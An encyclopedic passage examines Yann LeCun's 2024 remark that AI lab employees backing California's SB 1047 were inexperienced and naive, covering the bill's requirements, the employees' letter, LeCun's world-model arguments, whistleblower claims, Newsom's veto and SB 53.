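# Yann LeCun's 2024 remark that AI lab employees backing California's SB 1047 were inexperienced and naïve

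## The bill, the employees' letter and what LeCun wrote

On 11 September 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote on X that supporters of California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, as VentureBeat reported. He attributed this to inexperience, naïveté about how hard the next steps in the field would be, and overestimates of their employers' lead. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. Two days before LeCun's post, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies had asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign it. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September and gave his reasons in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024).

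LeCun, a French-American computer scientist, made his name at Bell Labs, where he led the development of an early convolutional neural network, a type of model that recognises images. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and had worked at Meta (then Facebook) since 2013. He had begun a postdoctoral year under Hinton at the University of Toronto in 1987. Hinton supported both the bill and the employees' letter, so in September 2024 LeCun was disagreeing with his former supervisor as well as with the staff of rival companies.

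### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the Senate passed a first version 32–1 in May. Wiener amended it heavily on 15 August after advice from industry. He removed a planned Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury, and replaced the disputed "reasonable assurance" standard with "reasonable care". The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on 28 August. The Senate, which had to vote again because of the changes, passed it 30–9 the next day. Newsom then had until 30 September to decide.

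The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a model was covered if its training both took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) produced a new covered model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would set the computing thresholds, while the dollar thresholds would remain and rise with inflation. The bill was meant to guard against models more advanced than any then known to exist, so whether California needed it depended a good deal on how quickly such models would arrive and what they would be able to do.

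Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol describing its tests for danger. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours and, from 2026, undergo a yearly independent audit.

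"Critical harm" had a narrow meaning, with four categories:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, carried out by a model or with its precise instructions, that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
- mass casualties or damage on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the conduct would be a serious crime if a human committed it;
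- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from a combination of programs to which the covered model had not materially contributed. It also excluded common complaints about AI in 2024, such as deepfakes, biased decisions and lost privacy, unless the harm reached that scale.

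"Reasonable care" is a familiar standard from negligence law, and the bill left courts to apply it. It directed them to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of companies making similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. No single factor would be decisive. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model just above the $100 million line, the maximum penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million. The state could also sue for damages.

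The whistleblower section barred developers from stopping employees who wanted to take information to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and from retaliating against those who did. Employees needed only reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the bill's safety rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reports of such a risk were protected even if the employer had broken no law, and even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover. Contractors and unpaid advisers working on such risks had the same protection. Developers also had to run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who had made the report.

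Daniel Kokotajlo quit his job as a governance researcher at OpenAI earlier in 2024 and then publicly alleged that he had seen the company violate its internal safety protocols, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). In June, he and more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google called for stronger whistleblower protections. He also signed the September letter.

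### The employees' letter

The signers published their letter on Monday 9 September, while the bill was on Newsom's desk. They wrote that "the most powerful AI models may soon pose severe risks", such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and wider access to biological weapons. They argued that it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, to test whether their models can cause severe harm and to adopt reasonable safeguards. They called SB 1047 "a meaningful step forward".

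Both examples correspond to categories of critical harm in the bill, and the tests and safeguards correspond to the duties it placed on developers before release. The signers didn't specify when "soon" was. Neither claim requires AI to match human intelligence in general, since a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a power company's network while remaining poor at much of what people do easily. LeCun's post was about the pace of progress, so it is relevant to the claim that severe risks may come soon, but has little relevance to the claim that companies can test for them.

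Counts of the signers differ slightly. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* gives 113, and Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* gives "around 120". The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, wrote of "120+" employees in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Late additions may account for the difference. The signers came mostly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

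The San Francisco Standard, which Tech.co quotes, counted 37 signers who then worked at companies opposing the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. OpenAI's stated objection was that the bill would slow innovation. If there were 113 signers in total, the other 76 included former employees and staff of companies that did not oppose the bill. Anthropic was the main such company. It had opposed an earlier version, but after the August amendments it concluded that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs". An Anthropic employee who signed therefore took a much smaller risk at work than an OpenAI employee who did. Some signers withheld their names.

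The best-known signer was Hinton, who had left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Jan Leike had co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which sought ways to control AI systems more capable than people. Chris Olah was a co-founder of Anthropic. William Saunders, like Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and become a whistleblower. Rob Keele was head of legal at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The letter was open to staff of every kind, not only those who worked on the models.

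### The post and its source

VentureBeat is the only source for the wording of LeCun's post. No full copy of the post has turned up, and neither has the text of the endorsement by Hinton that, according to VentureBeat, LeCun was answering. VentureBeat quotes only the phrase "distorted view" and one sentence, in which LeCun attributed the distortion to "their inexperience", "naïveté on how difficult the next steps in AI will be" and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead and their ability to make fast progress".

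The rest is the reporter's paraphrase. VentureBeat described the distorted view as being about AI's "near-term capabilities", which is plausible given the sentence about next steps and fast progress. The quoted sentence is specific enough to test, but the exact scope of the accusation is too uncertain to rely on, because it is unknown whether LeCun made exceptions or named the people he meant.

VentureBeat also placed the post "just one day after" Hinton endorsed the legislation, which is wrong, or at least badly put. Hinton had supported SB 1047 for more than a month. On 7 August Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, declared "strong support" for the bill and called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Their co-signatories were Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, and Stuart Russell,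 a computer scientist at Berkeley. Pillay and Booth (2024) reported the letter in TIME the same day. Fortune (2024) had already listed Hinton among the bill's supporters, and LeCun among its opponents, on 15 July. Only Hinton's public endorsement of the employees' letter can have been a day old on 11 September, and Axios had named him among its signers on the Monday.

LeCun's opposition was just as old. On 12 July, in a post that Fortune (2024) later reproduced, he recommended an argument against the bill by Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher. LeCun called the bill "ignominious" and wrote that it would "essentially kill open source AI" and slow or stop AI innovation. In July he was objecting to the law's effects, but in September he criticized the people who wanted it. Whether that criticism was right does not settle whether the bill was harmful or worth signing.

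### Whom he meant

The AI company employees who signed the letter are by far the most likely target of LeCun's remark. His post replied to an endorsement of their letter, and the words "their employer's lead" make sense only for staff of AI companies. VentureBeat described him as writing about "many of the bill's supporters", but these included Musk, a screen actors' union, Hollywood celebrities and a Harvard law professor, most of whom had no employer with a lead in AI to overestimate.

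LeCun's description fits some signers better than others. Leike, Kokotajlo and Saunders had left OpenAI, so although they could still overrate the company, they no longer stood to gain from its success as employees do. LeCun can hardly have thought Hinton inexperienced, since Hinton had supervised him 37 years before. Three signers worked at Meta, LeCun's own company, so if he meant everyone on the list, he was also telling colleagues that they overrated Meta's lead. He more probably meant current researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, although he doesn't name those companies in the surviving text of his remark.

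### The three charges

In his remark, LeCun assumes that the signers were wrong about AI's near future and tries to explain why. The parts of the remark need different evidence, and one can be true even if another is false.

LeCun's charge of inexperience meant that the signers had not worked in the field long enough to judge it, which their careers can confirm or refute. Inexperience alone does not show that a forecast is mistaken, since newcomers are sometimes right. LeCun had made a similar complaint months before SB 1047 existed. A collection of his posts on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, includes one from about the end of 2023 in which he answered the quip that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level) is always three to five years away. He replied that only "overly optimistic young guns", people raising money for AGI start-ups and "self-deluded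 technologists" talked like that, and that "serious" people always said 10 to 20 years.

When LeCun called the employees naïve about "the next steps in AI", he was criticizing their view of the research itself. He held that the field still lacked important ideas, and that people who expected steady improvement from existing methods underestimated how hard the missing parts would be. An experienced researcher can make that mistake as easily as a beginner. The relevant evidence is what AI systems have achieved since September 2024, and by what methods.

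The last charge, about employers, contains two separate claims, one about an employer's lead over its rivals, in time or capability, and one about its "ability to make fast progress", which is how quickly its own models improve. A company can improve very fast and have almost no lead because its competitors are improving just as fast. The signers' warning that severe risks might come soon depended on the speed of progress more than on any company's lead, since a dangerous capability is no safer when several companies reach it within a few months of one another.

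## LeCun's case: human-level AI is further off than the labs think

LeCun set out the view behind his post in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper on how machines might learn the way people and animals do. He published it in June 2022, two years before the post and five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He argued that large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly by predicting text, will not reach human-level AI by growing larger. He did not call human-level AI impossible, but he argued that supplying what LLMs lack would require solving open research problems. If he is right, people who extrapolate from the progress of LLMs will expect human-level AI too early.

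### What LLMs learn from text

LeCun began by noting that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while the self-driving systems of 2022 were still far less reliable, even after enormous amounts of data from human experts and millions of trials in simulation. He argued that the teenager already knows how heavy objects move, and can predict what happens to a car that takes a bend too fast without having to try it. Infants learn much of this in their first months, mostly by watching. They learn that hidden objects still exist, and later that unsupported objects fall. LeCun wrote that much of this knowledge never appears in any text, so the common sense that LLMs pick up from text is "very shallow and can be disconnected from reality".

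He also thought the training method would not carry over to the physical world. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he describes the basic method as blanking out some of the words in a piece of text and training a network to fill them in. Chatbots use a variant in which the missing word is always the next one. The model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its uncertainty is a list of 50,000 numbers, which a computer handles easily.

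Video is much harder to predict. A small colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 values. If each value can take 256 levels, the number of possible frames has more than 470,000 digits, and no model can list a probability for each. Most of the detail is also useless. A driver needs to know whether the car in front will brake, but not how the leaves on the roadside trees will move. LeCun concluded that a model has to discard irrelevant detail before it predicts, which LLM-type models do not do.

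His other objection concerned planning, which means comparing possible actions by their consequences before choosing one. An LLM produces its output one token at a time from the text so far. It has no separate part that predicts the state of the world after an action or scores that state against a goal. LeCun wrote that specifying a goal on the fly in such a model was "essentially impossible". That was too strong, since people now routinely give LLMs a goal in a sentence and leave them to work on it. The weaker claim, that LLMs plan less reliably than a system built for planning would, is still open.

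He has kept to this position. Before he left Meta in 2025, he said nobody would reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs", a remark quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. In a podcast interview the same year, he said we should expect new scientific discoveries from AI, but not from LLMs.

LeCun qualified his claim with the words "just by scaling." Developers now also train LLMs by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as programming and mathematics. The model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training reinforces what worked. Transformer credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding. In 2022 LeCun dismissed reinforcement learning as a main route to intelligence because a single reward number carries so little information that a system needs a huge number of trials.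 That objection is serious for a robot, which can break things and needs real time for each attempt, but much weaker for code, which a computer can test thousands of times an hour.

### What a world model would add

A world model, in LeCun's sense, takes an estimate of the present state of the world and a possible action, and predicts the next state. In symbols, s(t+1) = Pred(s(t), a(t)), where s is the state and a the action. A separate cost module gives each state a number, and lower is better. The system he proposed would then plan in a loop:

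1. A perception module estimates the current state from cameras and other sensors.
2. An "actor" module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. The cost module scores those states, and the system adds up the scores.
5. The actor adjusts the actions to lower the total, and repeats the prediction and scoring until it finds a good sequence.
6. The system carries out the first action, observes what happens and starts again.

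Engineers have used this procedure, called model-predictive control, since the 1950s. They usually write the equations of motion themselves, which is feasible for a rocket but not for a kitchen. LeCun wanted the machine to learn the model instead, largely from video.

LeCun's proposed method was the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns each video frame into a compact representation, and a second network predicts the representation of a later frame instead of its pixels, so the system can ignore unpredictable details such as the movement of leaves. If the encoder gave every frame the same representation, the predictions would always be correct but useless, so training also has to make the representations retain information. He wanted to stack several JEPAs, with the upper levels predicting further ahead in less detail, so that a system could plan a journey before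 planning each turn of the steering wheel.

LeCun acknowledged that he did not know whether the stacked version could learn from video at all. He called the module that was supposed to break a task into subgoals "the most mysterious" part of the design, and he expected the work to take many years. These are the sort of "next steps" whose difficulty he later accused the signers of underestimating. Since then, a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 has moved objects it had never seen before, but planning of this kind still works only for fairly short, specific tasks, according to Transformer.

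LeCun's case depends largely on whether a model that only predicts sequences can build an internal model of the world. In 2022 researchers trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found a representation of the board in its internal activity. This refutes the strongest form of LeCun's claim, that predicting sequences can't teach a model anything about the world behind them. But Othello has only 64 squares and fixed rules, so the result is little evidence that a model could learn physics this way. Another group later trained models to give almost flawless driving directions in New York City and found that their internal maps contained nonsensical routes. That supports a more modest form of the claim, that good prediction doesn't guarantee a sound world model.

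The argument applies best to skills that depend on the physical world. It gives much less reason to expect LLMs to stall at work done in text and code, which includes most of the work of breaking into computer networks.

### Why he thought the labs' leads were small

LeCun did not explain in the surviving text of his post why the signers overrated their employers' lead, but he had been arguing publicly for open research for at least a year. In September 2023 he told the US Senate's intelligence committee that he favoured a "rapid and free exchange" of ideas, papers, code and trained models, according to NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate*. That November, at an event for Meta's research lab FAIR, he said that those who do AI research in secret "fall behind", according to Verdict.

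The reasoning is roughly that a lab that publishes benefits from everyone who improves on its work, while a secretive lab has only its own staff. A secretive lab also can't keep its secrets for long, because researchers change jobs and a released product shows rivals what is possible. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, save other groups the cost of repeating the training. Insiders also plausibly overestimate how far ahead their employer is, because they see its unreleased work but only the released work of its rivals.

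The history of the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, partly supports him. Google researchers published it in 2017, but OpenAI worked out how to scale it and sell the result, and has since hired Noam Shazeer, one of its inventors. So Google got little lasting advantage from having the idea first. Even a temporary lead can matter a great deal, though, and Google had to change course to catch up with OpenAI on scaling.

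LeCun later said in a speech at Davos that the best open models now came from China, according to AI-RADAR's *LeCun and the Rise of Chinese Open Source Models*. This is some evidence that openness helps groups outside the leading American labs, but the best open model may still be well behind the best closed one.

### His objections to the bill

LeCun's opposition to SB 1047 rested on a principle he had held for years. The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021) quotes him as being "generally in favour of regulating a particular application rather than a technology". On this view, the law should regulate a dangerous medical device or a fraudulent service, but not the general-purpose model inside it. SB 1047 instead put its main duties on the model's developer.

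Lovely (2024) reports in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that LeCun asked on X in June 2024 whether the bill would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry". Lovely also quotes an undated post in which LeCun argued that start-ups and university research on large models both depend on open-source AI, and that "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die."

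Some accounts of his posts from this period are unreliable. *Yann LeCun Labels California SB1047 Author as "Doomsday Cult Master"* (2024), dated 1 July, names Nirit Weiss-Blatt as the bill's author, but Scott Wiener introduced it. The rest of the article closely resembles the post about start-ups, so LeCun probably wrote that post at about the same time.

LeCun argued that start-ups and universities build on models that large companies give away. If the law made a company responsible for what strangers did with a model after downloading it, the company might stop releasing its best ones, and start-ups and universities would lose them. Lovely replied that the bill covered only models costing at least $100 million to train, and asked how a company that could afford such a model could fail to afford safety tests. That is a good answer to the claim that start-ups would have to comply, but it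 doesn't address their loss of access to free models.

Other critics shared the worry about liability. Goldman (2024) reports in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that opponents said the bill left developers afraid of being held responsible for how customers used or modified their models. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, was more sympathetic to the bill's aims, but told Goldman that the drafting overlooked the public bodies and research coalitions that also train large models. Mark Lemley, a law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that a company that releases its code openly has essentially no way to track later changes or guarantee that an "off switch" works.

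Wiener had partly addressed this objection with an amendment that, according to Lovely, made clear that the shutdown requirement did not apply to open models. Under the final text, anyone whose fine-tuning of a covered model passed the bill's thresholds became responsible for the new version. Modifications below those thresholds remained a problem for the original developer, because removing a model's safeguards can cost very little. But the developer had to take reasonable care, not guarantee that no one would misuse the model. The bill was also aimed at models larger than any then known, so start-ups would have kept the open models they already used.

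SB 1047 would plausibly have made companies more hesitant to release their largest models. LeCun made a much stronger claim, that it would "essentially kill" open-source AI, which was never tested because the bill was vetoed.

### Meta, AMI Labs and a habit of mind

Meta, LeCun's employer, had an obvious interest in the outcome. It gave away the weights of its Llama models and lobbied against the bill, telling lawmakers that it would "deter AI innovation in California", as The Markup reported. Meta, Google and OpenAI also objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of the harm done by using them, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). LeCun held the same view. Lovely saw the whole fight as "AI's capitalists" defending their material interests, and LeCun's post could be attributed to the same motive.

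LeCun's opinions on open models and liability matched his interests, and outsiders cannot separate the two. But he had stated the principle in 2021, two years before Meta released its first Llama model. His opinion of LLMs was awkward for Meta, which was spending heavily to build them while he, its chief AI scientist, told audiences that they would not lead to human-level AI.

LeCun's later actions also count against the idea that he was speaking for Meta. Fortune (2025) reported that he left in late 2025, as the company turned towards more powerful LLMs under a new chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. LeCun kept his views on both LLMs and open models, and criticised Meta for betting on LLMs. In *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw), he recalls trying to interest Meta's leadership in a shared global model, an idea that "didn't quite fly" there. After leaving, he helped to start Project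 Tapestry, in which partners would train such a model together without handing over their data.

LeCun now has a different financial stake. His start-up, AMI Labs, is developing world models that predict the effects of actions, and it has raised over $1 billion without any plans to generate revenue, according to Transformer. Its value depends heavily on investors believing that LLMs will fall short. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, has predicted that companies will soon adopt the "world model" label to raise money. LeCun's stake in the company is a reason for caution about his 2026 statements on LLMs. It can't explain his September 2024 post, although by then he had already staked much of his scientific reputation on world models.

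The post's personal tone was also typical of LeCun. He had mocked the field's "young guns" before SB 1047 existed, and in January 2026 he called Wang "inexperienced". The word had some basis as a comment on Wang's research background, since he was in his twenties and had founded Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. In May 2026 LeCun told people not to listen to the heads of AI companies about how the technology would affect jobs. That advice is reasonable up to a point, since running an AI company does not make someone an expert on labour markets.

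But junior researchers, a start-up founder and the chiefs of the largest labs have very different careers and incentives. LeCun has found a reason to discount each of them, usually while disagreeing with them about LLMs. He may well have called the signatories inexperienced in September 2024 without looking closely at who they were.

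## The signers' case and the reactions to the post

The case for listening to AI company staff is that they use models before the public does, know the results of tests that their companies don't publish, and can tell whether colleagues follow their company's announced safety rules. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), who had both worked at OpenAI, made this argument in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, sent to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature on 22 August, two and a half weeks before the employees' letter. They wrote that if a developer is doing something seriously unsafe, its employees "will be the first to know".

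### What the insiders reported

Saunders and Kokotajlo said they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop AI safely. They said the company had told departing staff to give up the right to ever criticise it or lose shares they had already earned, worth millions of dollars. By their account, it had also allowed the release of GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures, suffered a major security breach while claiming strict controls, and fired a colleague partly for raising concerns about security. They also quoted Leike, who said on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

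These are mostly claims about how a company behaved. An employee can notice that an employer has skipped a step in its own procedure without having a theory of human-level AI or long research experience. LeCun's charges were about forecasting, so they don't apply to this part of the testimony. Saunders and Kokotajlo also conceded that the lapses had caused no catastrophe, because "truly dangerous systems have not yet been built". They worried that a company that broke its rules when little was at stake would do so again when the stakes were higher.

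Every item on the signers' list of lapses concerns one company, and they supported much of it with links to newspaper articles, so it contains less inside knowledge than their argument would suggest. In a response reported by Digital Trends, OpenAI disputed the accusation of hypocrisy but not the lapses. It called the letter a "mischaracterization of our position" and said it preferred federal rules to "a patchwork of state laws".

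At least 37 signers worked for companies that opposed the bill, and testimony usually deserves more weight when the witness risks something by giving it. *SB 1047 on Newsom's desk, Strawberry drops, Kendrick brings it* (2024) noted that many signers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI withheld their names, while only one at Anthropic did. The difference suggests that staff of the opposing companies feared trouble at work. Their support for the bill also fits poorly with LeCun's explanation, because an employee who thinks his company is far ahead, and about to pull further ahead, has a financial reason to oppose a law that might slow it down.

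Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed the bill, which weakens the reply that large companies sometimes welcome rules because small rivals can't afford to comply. That reply fits Anthropic a little better, although Anthropic had asked for changes that Saunders and Kokotajlo thought made the bill worse.

### How much the bill asked

Saunders and Kokotajlo argued that OpenAI and other developers had already agreed to most of the bill's requirements, in voluntary commitments made to the White House and at an international AI summit in Seoul. SB 1047 would have made the developers show the public that they were keeping those commitments, and face consequences if they weren't.

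Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just finished two years on leave at OpenAI, wrote in *In Support of SB 1047* that the bill "does remarkably little". He summarised it as a safety plan, protection for whistleblowers and the threat of a lawsuit after a catastrophe, a threat that presumably existed already. He was disagreeing with his former employer, but at less risk than many signers, since OpenAI had never given him shares or asked him to promise not to criticise it.

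Aaronson's summary leaves out the independent audits and the ban on releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. Nick Moran, a commenter on his blog, pointed out that the $10 million limit on a developer's responsibility for modified versions applied only to fine-tuning. If someone combined the model with other software, the original developer would still have to guard against the result, however much that person spent. Moran did not see how anyone could test for that without refusing to release model weights at all.

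Aaronson replied with a hypothetical case in which a company finds that its model could help almost anyone start a pandemic, trains it to refuse such requests, and publishes the weights. Someone else removes the safeguards with a day of computing, and a third person uses the result to kill ten million people. Aaronson thought that the company should share the blame and that the law's purpose was to stop it from publishing. His answer works for a danger the company has already found, but less well for one that depends on software nobody has written yet. The bill was therefore mild for a company that sells access to its model and considerably more demanding for one that publishes the weights, as Meta did.

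### Hinton's argument

In August, Hinton and his co-signatories, Bengio and colleagues, stressed that the bill set up no licensing regime. They also worried about AI agents acting without human oversight, as Pillay and Booth reported. In a separate statement, included in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Hinton called for "legislation with real teeth". He added that forty years earlier, when he was training early versions of the algorithms behind ChatGPT, nobody, himself included, would have predicted how far AI would progress.

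Hinton wasn't answering LeCun, but his remark bears on the charge of inexperience. By his account, the field's most experienced people underestimated how fast it would advance. That makes seniority a poor guide to who is right about timing, though it doesn't show that the next forecast will also be too low.

### The reactions to LeCun's post

Few reactions to the post are on record. No direct reply from Hinton or any other signer has turned up, nor has any public endorsement of LeCun's description of them. There were probably replies on X at the time.

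The only original news report found is VentureBeat's, which presented the post as a "battle of the AI titans" between LeCun and Hinton. The article quoted Andrew Ng's complaint that the bill regulated a general-purpose technology instead of its applications. Ng agreed with LeCun about the law, not about its supporters. The article also linked Hinton with fears that AI could threaten humanity's existence, although the letter he had endorsed gave biological weapons and cyberattacks as its examples.

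The post was unusual because LeCun aimed his charges mostly at little-known staff of AI companies. Framing it as a disagreement between two famous friends made a good story but obscured this. VentureBeat did not quote a response from any signer.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had written a great deal in favour of the bill, published his weekly newsletter, *AI #81* (2024), the next day. Its contents list has an entry for "Various new support for SB 1047" but none for LeCun's post. This is weak evidence that the post drew little attention, since the whole bill got only one entry.

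### Explaining a belief and refuting it

LeCun gave causes for the signers' belief, but a belief with bad causes can still be true, just as a hypochondriac can have cancer. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from.

What causes people to issue a warning affects how far an outsider should rely on it. If lab employees had an 80 percent chance of issuing a warning when the danger was real and a 20 percent chance when it wasn't, their warning would multiply the odds of danger by four. If inexperience made them 80 percent likely to issue it in either case, the warning would leave the odds unchanged. So LeCun's charge, if fully proved, would mean that the letter isn't evidence of either danger or safety.

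To show that the signers were naïve, LeCun needed evidence beyond their disagreement with him. He could have pointed to their failed forecasts, or shown that equally well-informed researchers outside the labs saw less danger. The surviving text of his post does neither. If the only sign of the signers' naïveté is that they expect fast progress, the argument is circular. Some evidence available in September 2024 also counted against him. Bengio, Russell and Lessig supported the same bill, and they had no AI company of their own whose lead they might overrate.

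A better reason for caution is that people who sign an open letter are volunteers, so their letter shows that some insiders are worried but reveals very little about what most insiders think. This was still true in July 2026, when more than 1,200 lab employees asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI development if necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Zvi quoted a tally in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that put the signers at about 4 percent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The 2026 signers also ran less risk than many of the 2024 signers, because OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

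LeCun's argument can be turned on him. A critic could say that he thought the next steps were hard because his job at Meta and his long commitment to world models meant he needed them to be. That would not refute his view, just as his remark did not refute the signers' case. The bill's supporters argued the same way when it suited them. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that OpenAI's complaints "don't seem in good faith", and Aaronson observed that the opponents all had "strong financial stakes in being left unregulated".

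LeCun has continued to explain his opponents' beliefs, but his explanations have varied. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "deluded". *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next month he wrote that Amodei had always hyped the dangers of AI so that open models would become illegal and Amodei would "stay in control". Anthropic says it never sought a ban. If Amodei is deluded, he believes his own warnings, but he could exaggerate them to gain control without believing them. Both explanations could be partly true, but neither helps anyone find out whether the warnings are correct.

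### What the letter did not need

If LeCun was right that the signers overrated their employers' lead, the case for a law would be stronger. If rivals are only a few months behind, one company's caution delays a dangerous model by only a few months, so a rule that binds every large developer is more useful than any single company's promise.

The letter's case didn't depend on human-level AI either. When a commenter demanded one example of how a chatbot could be dangerous, Aaronson pointed out that programmers were already using LLMs to write working code. He thought some of that code would soon run factories, dams or power stations, where flaws could cause disasters. He also said the bill might be "a piece of tissue paper in the path of an approaching tank" against a sudden leap to superhuman AI. He argued that it would make the most difference if dangers grew gradually, so that governments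 had time to respond. On that view, the slow progress LeCun expected was a reason to want the bill.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, doubts that they are intelligent but still fears them. In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the issue was whether companies could control their models and whether they let the models roam the internet, not how "powerful" the models were. He thinks the models lack the common sense to avoid doing harm. LeCun also says that LLMs lack common sense, but he treats this mainly as a limit on what they can achieve.

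LeCun's objection is a fair challenge to the word "soon". If dangerous models were ten years away, California could wait and write a better law. Another of Aaronson's commenters compared the bill to regulating the first car makers before anyone had died in an accident. Aaronson answered that people who think AI is harmless should not mind a liability rule that has serious consequences only after serious harm. A third commenter pointed out that the bill also required safety plans in advance, and said companies might copy one another's plans to protect themselves in court, so that all the plans would fail in the same way. The worry about copying is reasonable, because the bill required courts to compare a developer's protocol with those of its peers.

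### The veto and SB 53

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover. It selected them by their cost and the computing power used in training, although smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", and he warned that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, involved critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", and noted that in the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks of AI.

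Newsom and LeCun both worried about innovation and agreed that the law should consider how people use AI, but they disagreed about the danger. Newsom wrote in his message that AI capabilities were growing "at an impressive pace" and that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve". He did not mention open-source AI, LeCun's main concern in July, or question the experience of the bill's supporters. His demand for evidence comes closest to LeCun's complaint, since it implies that the warnings of worried employees were not enough, but it applies equally to LeCun's confidence that the next steps would be hard.

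Newsom's stated reasons for the veto may not have been his real ones. Wiener replied that Newsom's veto message had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and he called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". In *Sad times for AI safety*, Aaronson called the explanation about small models "disingenuous". A commenter there answered that the demand for evidence was a better reason and deserved a reply.

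Newsom then convened a working group, which in June 2025 recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. That September he signed SB 53, which the AI Safety Newsletter called the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks when they report those risks, but it does not bar the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

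## How the three charges have held up

### Inexperience

LeCun's charge of inexperience does not fit the best-known signers, though it would be accurate if most signers had spent only a few years in AI research, and it would matter if such people made worse forecasts. Hinton had worked on neural networks since the 1970s. In 1986 he co-wrote the paper that popularised backpropagation, the method still used to train almost every neural network. He shared the Nobel Prize in Physics a month after LeCun's post. Olah has no university degree, but by 2024 he had done about ten years of research at Google Brain, OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly on what the parts of a neural network compute. Leike finished a doctorate on reinforcement learning in 2016 and worked at DeepMind before OpenAI. In 2017 he co-wrote a paper on training AI from human preferences, an approach that later helped turn raw LLMs into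 usable chatbots.

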